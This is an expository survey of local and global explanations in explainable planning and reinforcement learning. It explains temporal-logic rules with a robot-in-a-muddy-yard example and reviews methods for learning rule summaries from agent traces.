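# Local and Global Explanations of Agent Behaviour in Explainable Planning

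## Agents, trajectories, rules and the scope of an explanation

Explainable planning is a field of artificial intelligence research that aims to make the behaviour of autonomous agents understandable to the people who use, supervise or build them. An autonomous agent is a system that chooses its own series of actions to pursue a goal, such as a delivery robot or a program that routes electricity through a network. A global explanation describes how an agent behaves in general, over many runs or in every situation it could meet, while a local explanation concerns a single decision or moment.

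Suppose an observer has been told that a household robot "always wipes its feet before going in", then sees the robot crossing the lawn and asks what it is doing. The general statement can be true without answering that question. The robot could be heading for the doormat with muddy feet, heading for the door after wiping them, or not going in at all. To answer, the observer needs a record of what the robot has done and a version of the statement precise enough to check against that record at a chosen moment.

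### Planners, policies and black boxes

A planner is a program that works out what an agent should do. Čyras, Badrinath and colleagues (2020), in *Machine Reasoning Explainability*, count planning as a branch of machine reasoning, whose systems join a model of the problem to a general-purpose solving mechanism. In planning, the model describes the effect of each action. Chakraborti, Sreedharan and Kambhampati (2020), in *The Emerging Landscape of Explainable Automated Planning & Decision Making*, write it as a transition function:

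δ : A × S → S × ℝ

S is the set of states the agent can be in, and A is the set of its actions. For each action in each state, the function gives the resulting state and the cost of reaching it. The planning algorithm takes this problem and a property the user wants in a solution, such as lowest cost, and produces a plan or a policy. A plan is a sequence of actions that leads from the agent's current state to a goal state, and its cost is the sum of the costs of its steps. A policy gives, for every state, either one action or a probability for each possible action.

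A plan for crossing a yard is a list of moves. If wind pushes the robot off its path, the list may contain nothing useful for its new position, but a policy covers that position too. Someone with access to the policy can therefore answer questions about situations that never came up, which nobody can do from the record of a single run.

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns which actions lead to reward by trying them. Its designers usually describe the task as a Markov decision process, which Saulières (2026), in *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, defines as a tuple ⟨S, A, R, p⟩. S and A are again states and actions. R is the reward function, which scores the immediate outcome of an action in a state, and p gives the probability of each possible next state after that action. These probabilities depend only on the current state and action, so the state must include any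 relevant history. A deterministic policy maps each state to one action, π(s) = a, while a stochastic policy gives each action a probability, π(a|s). The agent aims to maximise its expected total reward.

Observers often cannot look inside an agent's policy, because it may be a large neural network or its maker may keep it secret. An agent is a black box if observers can see what it does but not how it chooses. Saulières calls methods "model-agnostic" if they treat the agent as a black box and derive explanations from its observed behaviour or from a surrogate, a simpler model that imitates the agent.

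### One run in a muddy yard

A trajectory is the sequence of states and actions in one run of the agent. In *Pointwise-in-Time Explanation for Linear Temporal Logic Rules*, Brindise and Langbort (2023) use the example of a yard with grass, two patches of mud and a doormat. A wall with a door separates the yard from a room with a floor and a sink. They model this world as a Kripke structure, which is a finite set of states with the permitted moves between them and a set of labels for each state.

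A label is a simple statement that is true or false of a state. The six labels needed for the yard are outside, inside, muddy, wiped, washed and impassable. A trace is a trajectory with each state replaced by the set of labels that are true of it. The robot's run has twelve time steps, numbered from 0, and its actions are the moves from each place to the next.

| Step | Place | Labels that hold |
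|---|---|---|
| 0 | grass | outside |
| 1 | grass | outside |
| 2 | mud | outside, muddy |
| 3 | grass | outside |
| 4 | grass | outside |
| 5 | mat | outside, wiped |
| 6 | grass | outside |
| 7 | grass | outside |
| 8 | door | outside, inside |
| 9 | floor | inside |
| 10 | floor | inside |
| 11 | sink | inside, washed |

In this trace, the doorway at step 8 is labelled both "outside" and "inside", so any rule about going in treats the robot as inside once it reaches the door. The label "muddy" describes the place, not the robot, so it holds only at step 2, even though the robot's feet are still muddy at step 3. Steps 0, 1, 3, 4, 6 and 7 therefore all have the single label "outside". An observer who glances at the lawn during one of these steps cannot tell whether the robot still has mud to wipe off, as at step 3, or has already wiped it off, as at step 6, without knowing the earlier steps.

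The labels are also coarser than the states the robot's planner uses. From grass the robot moves to mud, the mat and the door at different steps, so the planner's state presumably includes at least a position on a map. Traces usually lose such detail, and what an observer can explain from a trace depends on what the person who chose the labels thought worth recording.

The word "trace" has a second use in this literature. *Explainable Planning* (Fox, Long and Magazzeni, 2017) uses "execution trace" for a record of observation-action pairs, which is closer to a trajectory than to a sequence of label sets.

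### Rules over finite traces

A rule is a statement about order and time that a trace can satisfy or violate. Most researchers in this area write rules in linear temporal logic (LTL). LTL began as a specification language for concurrent programs, as De Giacomo and Vardi recount in *Linear Temporal Logic and Linear Dynamic Logic on Finite Traces*. Planning researchers adopted it to express goals that extend over time, constraints on plans, and preferences among plans.

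LTL combines labels with the logical connectives ¬ (not), ∧ (and), ∨ (or) and → (if … then), and adds operators for time. *Neurosymbolic Learning of Interpretable World Models* (Andreoni, Ronzani and colleagues, 2026) uses such formulas to teach a neural network to recognise objects in game images, and uses the first four operators below with the same meanings. Brindise and Langbort's list also includes weak until. The letters φ and ψ stand for any formula.

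| Operator | Holds at step t if | Example from the yard |
|---|---|---|
| X φ (next) | there is a step t + 1, and φ holds there | X muddy holds at step 1 |
| F φ (eventually) | φ holds at t or at some later step | F washed holds at step 0, because of the sink at step 11 |
| G φ (always) | φ holds at t and at every later step | G inside holds at step 8 |
| φ U ψ (until) | ψ holds at t or later, and φ holds at every step before that | outside U inside holds at step 0 |
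| φ W ψ (weak until) | φ U ψ holds, or φ holds all the way to the end | ¬inside W wiped holds at step 2, because of the mat at step 5 |

The other temporal operators can be defined from next and until. On a trace whose last step is n, the formula φ U ψ holds at step i exactly when there is some j with i ≤ j ≤ n such that ψ holds at j and φ holds at every k with i ≤ k < j. F φ is short for "true U φ", and G φ is short for ¬F¬φ, which means that φ never fails. A → B means ¬A ∨ B, so it is true whenever A is false.

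Until and weak until differ only when the awaited event never happens. For example, a robot might step in mud and spend the rest of its run outdoors without passing the mat. From the muddy step on, it satisfies ¬inside W wiped because it stays outside, but it violates ¬inside U wiped because until requires the wiping to happen.

A trace satisfies a rule if the rule holds at step 0. A rule holds at a later step exactly when it is satisfied by the suffix from that step, which is the part of the trace from that step to the end. The arguments of a rule are the smaller rules that its outermost operator applies to. For example, the arguments of "F inside → F washed" are "F inside" and "F washed".

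Logicians first defined LTL on infinite sequences, which suit systems that should never stop, such as an operating system. A robot's run ends, and some formulas change their meaning on a finite trace. "Next" is false at the last step, whatever formula follows it. For example, X inside and X ¬inside are both false at step 11 of the muddy yard run, because there is no step 12. G F φ, "always eventually φ", also changes. On an infinite trace, G F washed would mean that the robot keeps returning to the sink forever, but on a finite one, as De Giacomo and Vardi point out, it means only that the last step has the label washed. F G washed means the same on a finite trace, so the muddy yard run satisfies both formulas merely because it ends at the sink. Putting a condition between the two operators makes the formula useful again, as in G(muddy → F wiped), "whenever the robot steps in mud, it wipes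 at that step or later".

The finite and infinite readings often agree, and De Giacomo, De Masellis and Montali (2014) suggest in *Reasoning on LTL on Finite Traces* that this is why earlier authors wrongly confused the two. Every rule about the yard below uses the finite reading.

LTL is also limited in a way that matters for explanation, because its formulas describe only the runs that actually happen. De Giacomo and Vardi note that LTL can express that an action occurs only when its precondition holds, but not that the action is possible whenever the precondition holds. In the yard, an LTL rule can record that the robot went through the door at step 8, but it cannot record that the robot could have stayed on the grass.

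### Four rules and two altered runs

Brindise and Langbort give the robot four rules. The table gives each rule's result on the recorded run and on two altered versions of it. In the "no mud" run, step 2 is grass, so the robot never gets muddy. In the "no wipe" run, step 5 is grass, so it never wipes. All other steps are unchanged.

| Rule | Formula | In words | Recorded run | No mud | No wipe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
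| 1 | F outside | Be outside at some point | satisfied | satisfied | satisfied |
| 2 | F inside → F washed | If ever inside, wash at some point | satisfied | satisfied | satisfied |
| 3 | G(muddy → (¬inside W wiped)) | Whenever muddy, stay out until wiped | satisfied | satisfied | violated |
| 4 | G(¬impassable) | Never enter an impassable place | satisfied | satisfied | satisfied |

Rule 3 is the one that corresponds to the observer's sentence. Its "always" applies the condition in brackets at each of the twelve steps. The condition is true at eleven of them because the robot is not on mud. At step 2 the robot is on mud, so it must stay out until it wipes. It does this by reaching the mat at step 5, before the door at step 8. In the "no wipe" run, the robot reaches the door without wiping, so the rule is false. In the "no mud" run, the rule is true only because the robot is never on mud.

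Writing the sentence as a formula also requires choosing between two meanings. "Always wipes its feet before going in" could mean Rule 3, which requires wiping only after mud, or it could mean that the robot wipes before entering whether or not it has met mud. For a run with a single entry, the second meaning is ¬inside W wiped, checked from step 0. The two versions agree on all three runs in the table. They differ on a run where the robot enters without having met mud or wiped, because Rule 3 holds there and the stricter version fails. The recorded run alone gives no grounds for preferring either version.

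The four rules also differ in kind. Rule 4 may be true more because of the yard than because of the robot, since the wall is impossible to cross under any policy. Andreoni and colleagues write a formula of nearly the same form, that the agent and a wall never occupy the same cell, and treat it as background knowledge about a game's environment. A list of true rules can easily mix facts about the surroundings with habits of the agent, and the notation does not distinguish them.

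Brindise and Langbort assume that they know in advance which rules constrain the agent, but an observer of a black-box agent has to infer rules from recorded runs. A rule summary is a set of rules that the observed trajectories satisfy, and an agent can satisfy a rule without following it. For example, the robot might pass over the mat because the mat lies on the shortest route to the door. Fidelity is how closely an explanation matches what the agent does or how it decides. A rule summary can have perfect fidelity to the robot's recorded behaviour and still be wrong about how it decides.

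### Policy, trajectory, time step

An explanation can cover an agent's whole policy, one trajectory (a particular sequence of interactions with the environment), or one time step (a particular action in a given situation). Saulières reviews more than 250 papers on explainable reinforcement learning and sorts them by these three scopes.

In the yard, a question about the policy would be whether the robot looks for a mat after any mud, including mud on routes it has never taken, which one run cannot establish. A question about the trajectory would be whether the robot wiped between the mud and the door on this occasion, which the trace shows. The observer at the window asks about a time step. Brindise and Langbort answer such questions with a pointwise-in-time explanation, which labels each rule as active, satisfied, inactive or violated at the chosen step.

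Rule summaries fall between the first two scopes, because an observer computes them from trajectories but people naturally read them as descriptions of the policy. The word "always" adds to the confusion. In Rule 3, the operator G covers the steps of a single trace, though some authors read it as "globally". In everyday speech, "the robot always wipes its feet" also covers future runs. Getting from the claim about one trace to the everyday claim requires more runs and some reason to think that they cover the situations that matter.

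A question about one time step may need evidence from other steps. Fox and colleagues describe a planner for an electricity network that reversed the current through a transformer early in the afternoon. It did so to keep the network within its thermal limits during the evening peak, when demand would be too high to reconfigure anything. Baier, Keane and colleagues, in *Explanations for Sequential Decision-Making*, raise a related problem with feature attribution, which scores how much each part of an input influenced a neural network's output. Feature attribution can show which features led an agent to pick an action, but not how the action serves the agent's long-term objective. Brindise and Langbort's method also considers an entire plan, whether the agent has already carried it out or only predicts that it will.

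### What different authors mean by "local" and "global"

Authors divide these three scopes between "local" and "global" in different ways. Chakraborti and colleagues say that in planning, a local explanation can be of a given plan and a global one of the model in general. Krarup, Krivic and colleagues (2021), in *Contrastive Explanations of Plans Through Model Restrictions*, similarly say that local explanations focus on the proposed plan and its properties, while global ones address the assumptions behind it or the process that built it. A few pages later, though, their local questions are about specific decisions, such as why the plan contains one action and not another. In reinforcement learning, the usual contrast is between one state and the whole policy. *A Survey of Global Explanations in Reinforcement Learning* (Amitai and Amir, 2024) classes an explanation as global if it describes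 the agent's overall strategy and local if it explains the agent's decision in a specific world state. Sets of logical rules are one of its three main types of global explanation. Brindise and Langbort contrast explanations of single time steps with explanations of the full plan.

| Authors | Narrow side | Broad side |
|---|---|---|
| Chakraborti and colleagues | one given plan | the model in general |
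| Krarup and colleagues | the proposed plan, or one decision in it | the model's assumptions, or how the planner reaches decisions |
| Amitai and Amir | the decision in one world state | the agent's overall strategy |
| Brindise and Langbort | one time step | the full plan |

The statement "on this run the robot wiped its feet between the mud and the door" is local by the planning definition, because it concerns one plan. For Brindise and Langbort it counts as broad, because it covers the whole trajectory. The two reinforcement learning categories don't clearly cover it, since it describes neither a single state nor the policy. A reader who moves between these papers has to check each time which scope the author means.

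From here on, a global explanation describes the agent's behaviour in general, over its whole policy or many runs, and a local explanation explains one decision or one moment. A rule summary is therefore global, and a pointwise-in-time explanation is local. A summary of a single run, like the one in the yard, is global in form but has very little evidence to support it.

Krarup and colleagues showed plans from three planning scenarios to 15 participants and collected 168 questions, of which 157 began with "why". They class about 90% of the questions as local ones that contrast what the plan does with some alternative. The study was small, and its hypothesis concerned people who already know the planner's model well, so we can learn little from it about newcomers. They also describe an automated drilling project in which users at first asked mostly global questions, to check that the model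 was right, and turned to local ones as they came to trust it. That order seems plausible, and would mean that demand for local explanations grows with experience of the system.

### Explainable planning and explainable reinforcement learning

The different vocabularies probably reflect what each field has available to explain. A planner works from an explicit model, and Fox and colleagues based their early case for explainable planning on this. Modellers in the field try to describe what actions do without advising the planner which to choose, so a user can understand the model without knowing how the planner searches. "Global" can then naturally refer to the model. Sometimes the model is all there is to explain. Sarwar (2025), in *Explainable Planning for Hybrid Systems*, devotes two chapters to planning problems that have no solution, and therefore no plan or trajectory to ask about. A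 reinforcement learning agent may have no model that a person could read, but it always has a policy, and in that field "global" refers to the policy.

Baier and colleagues distinguish planning from reinforcement learning by where decisions come from. Planning methods generate them from a model of the task, while reinforcement learning methods learn them from experience. Markov decision processes therefore belong to both fields, since planners can solve them when they have the model. They find no explanation method in either field that could not in principle apply in the other, and they attribute the fields' different priorities to the information each kind of system has and to which problems seem pressing to its practitioners. Reinforcement learning researchers have put much effort into conveying whole policies to people, sometimes through logical rules. Explainable planning has done less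 of this, although a plan can run to hundreds or thousands of steps. Planning researchers have developed ways to correct a user's mistaken picture of the task, but reinforcement learning has adopted very little of that work. Rule summaries and pointwise-in-time explanations ought to transfer between the fields more easily than most methods, because a trace looks the same whether a planner or a trained network chose the actions.

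## Producing a rule summary from recorded behaviour

Software engineers did much of the early work on inferring rules from traces, because they wanted to use program logs to recover the rules that the programs follow. *LTLf Learning Meets Boolean Set Cover* (2025) names Texada (2015) as the first tool to support every LTL formula on finite traces.

To summarise recorded behaviour as rules, an observer chooses labels, collects traces, defines a space of candidate formulas, searches it, scores the results and reports the best rules. Methods differ mainly in how they search and score, and in whether they need examples of bad behaviour as well as good.

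### The steps applied to the yard

For the yard, the labels and one trace already exist. LTL has infinitely many formulas, so the next step is to limit the candidates. One way is to use templates, which are formulas with blanks for labels. *Bayesian Inference of Linear Temporal Logic Specifications for Contrastive Explanations* (Kim, Muise and colleagues, 2019) uses seven templates of a kind common in software verification. The last column below counts how many versions of each template hold on the recorded run when its blanks are filled from the six labels, with a different label for each blank.

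| Template | Formula | Meaning | Hold on the run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Global | G p | p holds throughout | 0 of 6 |
| Eventuality | F p | p holds at some point | 5 of 6 |
| At most once | G(p → (p W G¬p)) | p holds during one unbroken stretch at most | 6 of 6 |
| Stability | F G p, and p at most once | p starts and then lasts to the end | 2 of 6 |
| Until | p U q | p holds until q does | 8 of 30 |
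| Response | G(p → X F q) | after p, q follows later | 14 of 30 |
| Precedence | ¬p W (q ∧ ¬p) | if p ever holds, q held earlier | 15 of 30 |

Of the 114 candidates, 50 are true of a single twelve-step run. One of them is a useful precedence rule, "if the robot is ever inside, it wiped earlier", which almost exactly matches the stricter reading of the observer's sentence. The same template also gives "if the robot is ever inside, it was in mud earlier", which is true of this run but probably an accident of the route.

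Other true rules are useless on any run like this one. The formula "impassable U outside" means "the robot is in an impassable place until it is outside", and it holds because the robot is already outside at step 0. Four more "until" formulas hold for the same reason. Another eleven hold only because their condition, that the robot is in an impassable place, is never met. The hard part is choosing from the list of 50, which a computer can produce almost instantly.

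### Learning from good and bad runs

One way to choose is to collect runs of a second kind and keep only rules that distinguish the two kinds. In *Learning Interpretable Models Expressed in Linear Temporal Logic*, Camacho and McIlraith (2019) look for the smallest formula that holds on every trace in a positive set and on no trace in a negative set. A formula's size is the number of labels (plain or negated), connectives and temporal operators in it, so F wiped has size 2 and ¬inside U wiped has size 3.

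Their program uses no templates. It starts at size 1 and checks whether any formula of that size separates the two sets. It translates this question into a Boolean satisfiability problem, a list of constraints on true-or-false variables, and passes it to a standard solver. Some variables fix which operator or label stands at each position in the formula. Others track which parts of the formula hold at each step of each trace. If the solver finds values that meet every constraint, the program reads the formula off them. Otherwise it raises the size by one and tries again. The loop always ends if no trace is in both sets, because some formula, however long, will separate them by spelling out the given traces step by step.

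In the yard example, suppose the recorded run and the "no mud" run are positive and the "no wipe" run is negative. No formula of size 1 works, because all three runs have the same label at step 0. At size 2 the search finds F wiped, "the robot wipes at some point", and stops. This rule classifies all three runs correctly, but it omits the requirement to wipe *before* going in, because no negative run shows a robot that wipes too late. Adding such a run would force the search to size 3, where ¬inside U wiped works.

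That formula requires wiping even when there was no mud. To make the rule depend on mud, the observer needs a positive run in which the robot avoids the mud, skips the mat and goes in. If this run matches the "no wipe" run everywhere except at step 2, any formula that separates them has to mention "muddy". The scope of the rule therefore depends heavily on which runs the observer thought to include.

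Camacho and McIlraith found the same effect in an experiment with Openstacks, a benchmark planning problem in which an agent assembles and ships orders. They designed four behaviours, each shipping five orders in a different fixed sequence, and learned formulas from up to ten traces of each. Most of the formulas had size 3. One that classified perfectly was "order 5 stays unshipped until the label 'stacks avail n4' holds", which does not give the shipping sequence. Camacho and McIlraith point out that these formulas distinguish the target behaviour from the others without describing it. They are adequate for recognising an agent, but someone who reads one as a summary will misunderstand what the agent does.

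The formulas classified behaviours about as accurately as a deep neural network, whose accuracy rose from 48% with one training trace per behaviour to 96% with three. Each formula took about 0.1 seconds to learn. In a separate test, the program could propose a formula to an oracle, which held the true formula and returned a trace on which the two disagreed. The program needed between 5 and 11 traces to learn each of six small formulas this way. Formulas larger than size 8 took much more computing time to learn. An observer of a black-box agent also has no such oracle.

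These formulas refer to particular objects, such as order 5. *Learning Interpretable Classifiers for PDDL Planning* (Lequen, 2024) instead learns first-order temporal formulas, which can refer to objects in general. A formula learned from small planning problems can then apply to larger ones that the agent has not solved. However, Lequen shows that learning such formulas is NP-hard.

### Mislabelled traces and Bayesian inference

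An exact search can fail because of one trace in the wrong set. *Learning Temporal Logic Properties* (2022) attributes such errors to noisy measurements and to uncertainty about how to categorise a run. The simplest remedy is to tolerate some mistakes. *Learning Linear Temporal Specifications from Demonstrations with Uncertainty* (2026) defines the loss of a formula as the share of traces that it puts in the wrong set:

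ℓ(T, φ) = (positive traces that violate φ + negative traces that satisfy φ) / (all traces in T)

The task is then to find the smallest formula with a loss below some threshold κ. This threshold is hard to set when there are few traces. With the three yard runs and κ = 0.4, the search would stop at the formula "outside", which means only that the robot starts outside. This formula misclassifies the "no wipe" run, but one error in three runs is below the threshold.

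Kim and colleagues handle noise with probabilities. They treat each formula as a hypothesis about how two sets of traces, A and B, differ:

P(φ | A, B) ∝ P(φ) × ∏ P(π | φ), with the product over every trace π in A and B

A candidate is one template, or several versions of the same template joined by "and". The prior P(φ) depends on weights for the template and the labels, and it falls with each version added. A designer can set the weights to favour labels that seem important. The likelihood P(π | φ) is 0.99 for a trace in A that satisfies φ and 0.01 for one that violates it. For traces in B, these values are swapped. Each trace that a formula misclassifies therefore makes the formula 99 times less probable but does not rule it out.

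The penalty on length removes some unnecessary conditions. In the yard example, `F wiped` and `F wiped ∧ F outside` fit the three runs equally well because the robot is outside at some point in each, but the shorter formula has the higher prior. Kim and colleagues make the same point by adding "eventually, the earth is round" to the end of a formula.

With six labels, even a template with two blanks has 2³⁶ possible combinations, or about 69 billion. That is too many to check one by one, so the program, BayesLTL, takes a random walk through the formulas. At each step it usually adds or removes one version of the current template, but one time in five it draws a new formula from the prior. It tends to accept moves to more probable formulas, so it returns the ones it visits most often.

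To test BayesLTL, Kim and colleagues planted a known rule in problems from six planning domains and generated 20 plans that obeyed it and 20 that broke it. Average accuracy ranged from 0.94 to 1.00, and each search took under five seconds. An exact learner by Neider and Gavran, with a five-minute limit, timed out on 3 to 20 of every 20 tasks. The comparison favours BayesLTL somewhat, because every planted rule came from the seven templates it searches. Its tolerance of noise is more impressive. When a quarter of the plans were swapped between the two sets, the formulas it found still averaged over 0.9 accuracy on the original data, while the exact learner found nothing once a tenth or more were swapped.

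In a trial on simulated air-combat exercises, BayesLTL could not find the expert's own rule because that rule combined different templates, which BayesLTL could not do. The expert had labelled 24 exercises, 16 as successes and 8 as failures, and BayesLTL found ten formulas with an accuracy of 0.96, misclassifying one exercise. One formula required that friendly losses always stay below 25% and that nobody ever shoots at the strike aircraft. Some of the others described facts about the simulation, such as losses passing through lower levels before reaching higher ones.

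The method can also return too many formulas to serve as a summary. On one planning problem, it found an average of 114.5 distinct ones. Kim and colleagues leave choosing a minimal set to future work.

### Learning from good runs only

Often there are no bad runs to learn from. Roy, Gaglione and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Interpretable Temporal Properties from Positive Examples Only*, note that collecting them could mean injuring patients or hitting pedestrians, and that observers of a black-box system can see only what it does. But with positive traces alone, the smallest formula that fits is "true", which holds on every possible trace and so gives no information about the system.

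Their solution is to prefer tight formulas, meaning ones that few traces satisfy. They accept a formula φ if it meets three conditions:

1. φ holds on every positive trace.
2. The size of φ is at most n.
3. No other formula that meets the first two conditions is strictly tighter than φ.

Without a size limit, the tightest formula would just list the recorded traces. The program starts with the formula "true" and looks for another that fits the traces. If the new formula is tighter, it replaces the old one. If not, the program generates a negative trace that rules the new formula out, and searches again.

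When there are few runs, a tight formula may describe the details of one run rather than the agent's general behaviour. In the yard, with n = 3, the formula X X muddy meets all three conditions. It means "two steps after the start, the robot is in mud", and a single run without mud would eliminate it.

Even a large set of traces does not guarantee the right rule. Roy and colleagues took 12 common LTL patterns and generated 10,000 traces from each. Their faster algorithm found a formula at least as tight as the original for only 5 of the 12, and the slower one did so for 3. In the other cases, the learned formula permitted some behaviour that the true rule forbids. The limit of 1,000 seconds per search may explain some of these failures.

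They also tried their algorithms on traces from a simulated drone. One learned rule was (F glide) → (G glide), which they read as "either the UAV always glides, or it never glides". Another was that a change of yaw always comes with a change of roll. That could reflect how aircraft turn rather than how this drone chooses its actions, the same ambiguity as with the wall in the yard.

Robotics researchers have built a preference for restrictive rules into probabilistic models. *Interactive Robot Training for Non-Markov Tasks* (2020) describes a model that infers a task from a teacher's demonstrations. Its formulas specify what must always hold, what must eventually happen and in what order. If two formulas both fit the demonstrations, the more restrictive one gets the higher likelihood, because a run is unlikely to satisfy many clauses by luck. The penalty in BayesLTL does nearly the opposite.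 It can favour short formulas because BayesLTL also uses negative traces, which already count against loose formulas. *Supervised Bayesian Specification Inference from Demonstrations* (2021) reports up to 90% similarity between the inferred and true specifications in a synthetic task and a table-setting task.

### Telling two random policies apart

The methods so far check whether a rule holds on each trace. If wind blows the yard robot past the mat on one run in twenty, no rule about wiping holds on every run, even though the robot has a clear habit of wiping. *Learning Probabilistic Temporal Logic Specifications for Stochastic Systems* (Roy, Pote and colleagues, 2025) uses probabilistic LTL, where P>0.9[φ] means a run satisfies φ with probability above 0.9.

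Their tool, PriTL, compares two sets of policies. It needs more than recordings, because each policy comes with a model of its environment. Together they form a Markov chain, which gives the probability of moving from each state to every other. PriTL also reads LTL over infinite runs. It then works as follows:

1. It lists LTL formulas from small to large and skips redundant ones, such as F F p, which means the same as F p.
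2. For each formula φ, a model-checking program computes the probability that φ holds under each policy.
3. It takes the lowest probability among the positive policies, p, and the highest among the negative ones, n. If p − n is greater than a tolerance δ, it reports P>m[φ], where m is halfway between p and n.
4. If no single formula works, it tries combinations of the most promising ones with "and" and "or".

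If a careful robot wiped before entering in 95% of runs and a careless one did so in 45%, PriTL could output P>0.7[¬inside U wiped]. The tolerance, set to 0.05 in the experiments, prevents it from reporting negligible differences.

The main test used a simulated frozen lake, an 8-by-8 grid of slippery ice with holes and two campsites, a and b. In one comparison, the positive policies had learned to reach campsite a without falling into a hole, while the negative ones had learned only to reach it. In under two seconds, PriTL found P>0.76[G ¬hole], which means that the probability of never falling into a hole is above 0.76. This formula describes the difference between the two sets well, but it omits their shared goal of reaching campsite a.

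Roy, Pote and colleagues used PriTL to compare two versions of a protocol for exchanging secrets. With up to five secrets per exchange, the versions differed in how likely one party was to learn the other's secret first. With more than five, PriTL found no formula that separates the versions. Because PriTL searches exhaustively, this result shows that no such probabilistic formula exists within its limits on size, nesting and tolerance. A random search like that of BayesLTL could not show this.

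### Rules that link conditions to actions

LTL rules describe how a run unfolds. Other rules link the state at one step to the action the agent takes there, as decision trees and policy graphs do. Inductive logic programming, a form of machine learning that finds logical rules from examples and background facts, can learn rules of this kind. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents via Inductive Logic Programming* (Veronese, Zorzi and colleagues, 2026) applies it to trained agents. The method needs only pairs of states and actions, so a planner's traces would work just as well.

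Each pair becomes an example with three parts, which are the features of the state, the action the agent took and the actions it could have taken but did not. A learning program called ILASP then looks for the shortest set of rules that gives the right action in each example and none of the others. One test was a simulated warehouse in which two robots fetch shelves. The first rule for one robot was:

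forward :- V1 <= 1; ego(n); good_shelf(north, V1).

The action comes before the ":-" sign and its conditions after it. The rule means "move forward if you are carrying nothing and a shelf that is ready for delivery is at most one cell to the north". The features do not include which way the robot is facing, so "north" presumably means straight ahead.

Veronese and colleagues propose four metrics for such rules. In the table, "overlap" is the number of items that two sets share, divided by the number that appear in at least one of them.

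| Metric | What it measures | Result in the warehouse |
|---|---|---|
| Activation rate | of the times the agent took an action, the share in which the rules also gave that action | rose during training from about 8% to almost 30% |
| Feature coverage | the share of conditions in the rules that use a given feature | fell from 25% to 20% for the feature "goal" |
| Syntactic distance | 1 minus the overlap between two rule sets' conditions for the same action | did not fall much between the two robots |
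| Semantic distance | 1 minus the overlap between the actions that two rule sets give in the same situation | fell between the two robots for every action except "right" |

For example, if one rule set gives only "forward" in some situation and another gives both "forward" and "left", their semantic distance there is 1 − 1/2 = 0.5. The two distances can diverge. In the warehouse, the robots came to act more alike while their rules were still written differently. In a second test, two agents guarded a landmark against an intruder. The guards' rules remained almost as far apart in meaning from each other as from the intruder's, and Veronese and colleagues suggest that the guards had divided the work.

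Although the warehouse rules sound sensible, their activation rates are low, and even at the end of training they did not account for most of what the robots did. The rate for "load" grew a good deal, while the rates for movements stayed nearly flat. Veronese and colleagues' explanation is that movements can replace each other, since three left turns amount to one right turn, but only "load" picks up a shelf. When they applied the rules to larger warehouses, the rates fell for most actions but stayed fairly high for "load".

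The activation rate counts only the steps at which the agent took the action, so a rule with no conditions, such as "always move forward", would get 100% for "forward". ILASP discourages such rules during learning because each example also lists the actions that the agent did not take. But anyone who uses the activation rate to compare rule sets should also count how often a rule gives an action that the agent didn't take.

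Feature coverage has a similar weakness, because a feature can appear in many rules without making much difference. Veronese and colleagues therefore also scrambled the values of one feature at a time, for example by changing "carrying a good shelf" to "carrying a bad shelf", and measured the activation rate again. The rate fell most when they scrambled what the robot was carrying or where the good shelves were, and least when they scrambled the position of the other robot, so they suggest that this last feature could be dropped.

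### Checking a learned summary

A good first check is to test each rule on runs that the agent did not produce. A rule that also holds on those runs is probably about the environment or logic. Roy, Gaglione and colleagues describe a method by Kasenberg and Scheutz that builds this check into learning by looking for formulas that distinguish an agent's demonstrations from random behaviour in the same environment. Xu, Ornik and colleagues (2018), in *Information-Guided Temporal Logic Inference with Prior Knowledge*, instead score a formula by how much it adds to what the reader already believes. "Never enter an impassable place" would score close to zero for anyone who knows that the robot can't walk through walls, but it could score well for someone who has never seen the yard.

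Rules learned from too few runs usually change when more arrive, so it helps to repeat the learning with different amounts of data. Roy, Pote and colleagues did this with between 10 and 60 policies. For the task "reach campsite a, then campsite b", PriTL produced P>0.97[F b] from 10 policies, which leaves out a. From larger samples it produced P>0.94[F a] ∧ P>0.97[F b], which includes both campsites but not their order. This second formula stopped changing as the sample grew even though it lacked the order, so stability alone does not show that a rule is complete. The policies in the comparison were good and poor attempts at the same task, and presumably few of the poor ones failed by visiting the campsites in the wrong order.

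Missing labels are harder to notice, because the learned rules can all be true. One sign is that the agent does different things at steps with identical labels, as the yard robot does at the six steps labelled only "outside". No rule based on the current labels can predict all six moves. A label for muddy feet, true from step 2 to step 4, would allow a rule that fits step 4, such as "step onto the mat if your feet are muddy and the mat is next to you". LTL rules depend less on such labels because they can refer to earlier and later steps, but they cannot use a fact that nobody recorded at any step.

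Adding labels just in case would make more rules hold by accident on the same few runs, because each rule template would have more versions. With 6 labels, each two-blank template in the yard has 30 versions, and with 60 labels it would have 3,540.

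## What a true summary leaves unanswered about a moment

Even if the four yard rules correctly summarise the robot's behaviour, the observer at the window who sees the robot on the grass at step 3 can't tell from them what it is doing there. Brindise and Langbort point out more generally that rule inference shows which rules whole runs satisfy, but not which ones the agent is following at a given time or which are irrelevant then. *Local and diverse explanations for autonomous systems* (Brindise, 2025) describes explanations of single points in a trajectory as largely missing from both explainable planning and explainable reinforcement learning.

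### Rules that hold because nothing triggered them

The recorded run and the "no mud" run satisfy the same four rules. At step 3 both robots are on the grass with the single label "outside", and their traces are identical from then on. Both cross the mat at step 5 and reach the door at step 8. But only the robot in the recorded run has to wipe before it goes in. The other could skip the mat and still satisfy Rule 3. Someone who has only the list of rules can't tell which of the two robots is outside the window. Checking the rules again on the suffix from step 3 doesn't help, because the runs differ only in the mud at step 2.

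An "if A then B" rule is vacuously true on a trace where A never happens. Engineers who verify hardware and software treat vacuous truth as a warning sign. *Vacuity detection in temporal model checking* (2003) gives the example "every request is eventually followed by a grant", which holds in any system where nobody sends a request. Its method checks whether every part of a formula affects the formula's truth in the system. In the "no mud" run, replacing "wiped" in Rule 3 with any other label leaves the rule true, but in the recorded run, replacing it with "washed" makes the rule false because the robot reaches the door before the sink.

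A vacuous result may indicate to an engineer that the model or the specification contains a mistake, but a vacuous explanation may involve no mistake. A robot that stays out of the mud is behaving well, and Rule 3 may describe its habits correctly even though the rule has no bearing on what the robot is doing on the lawn.

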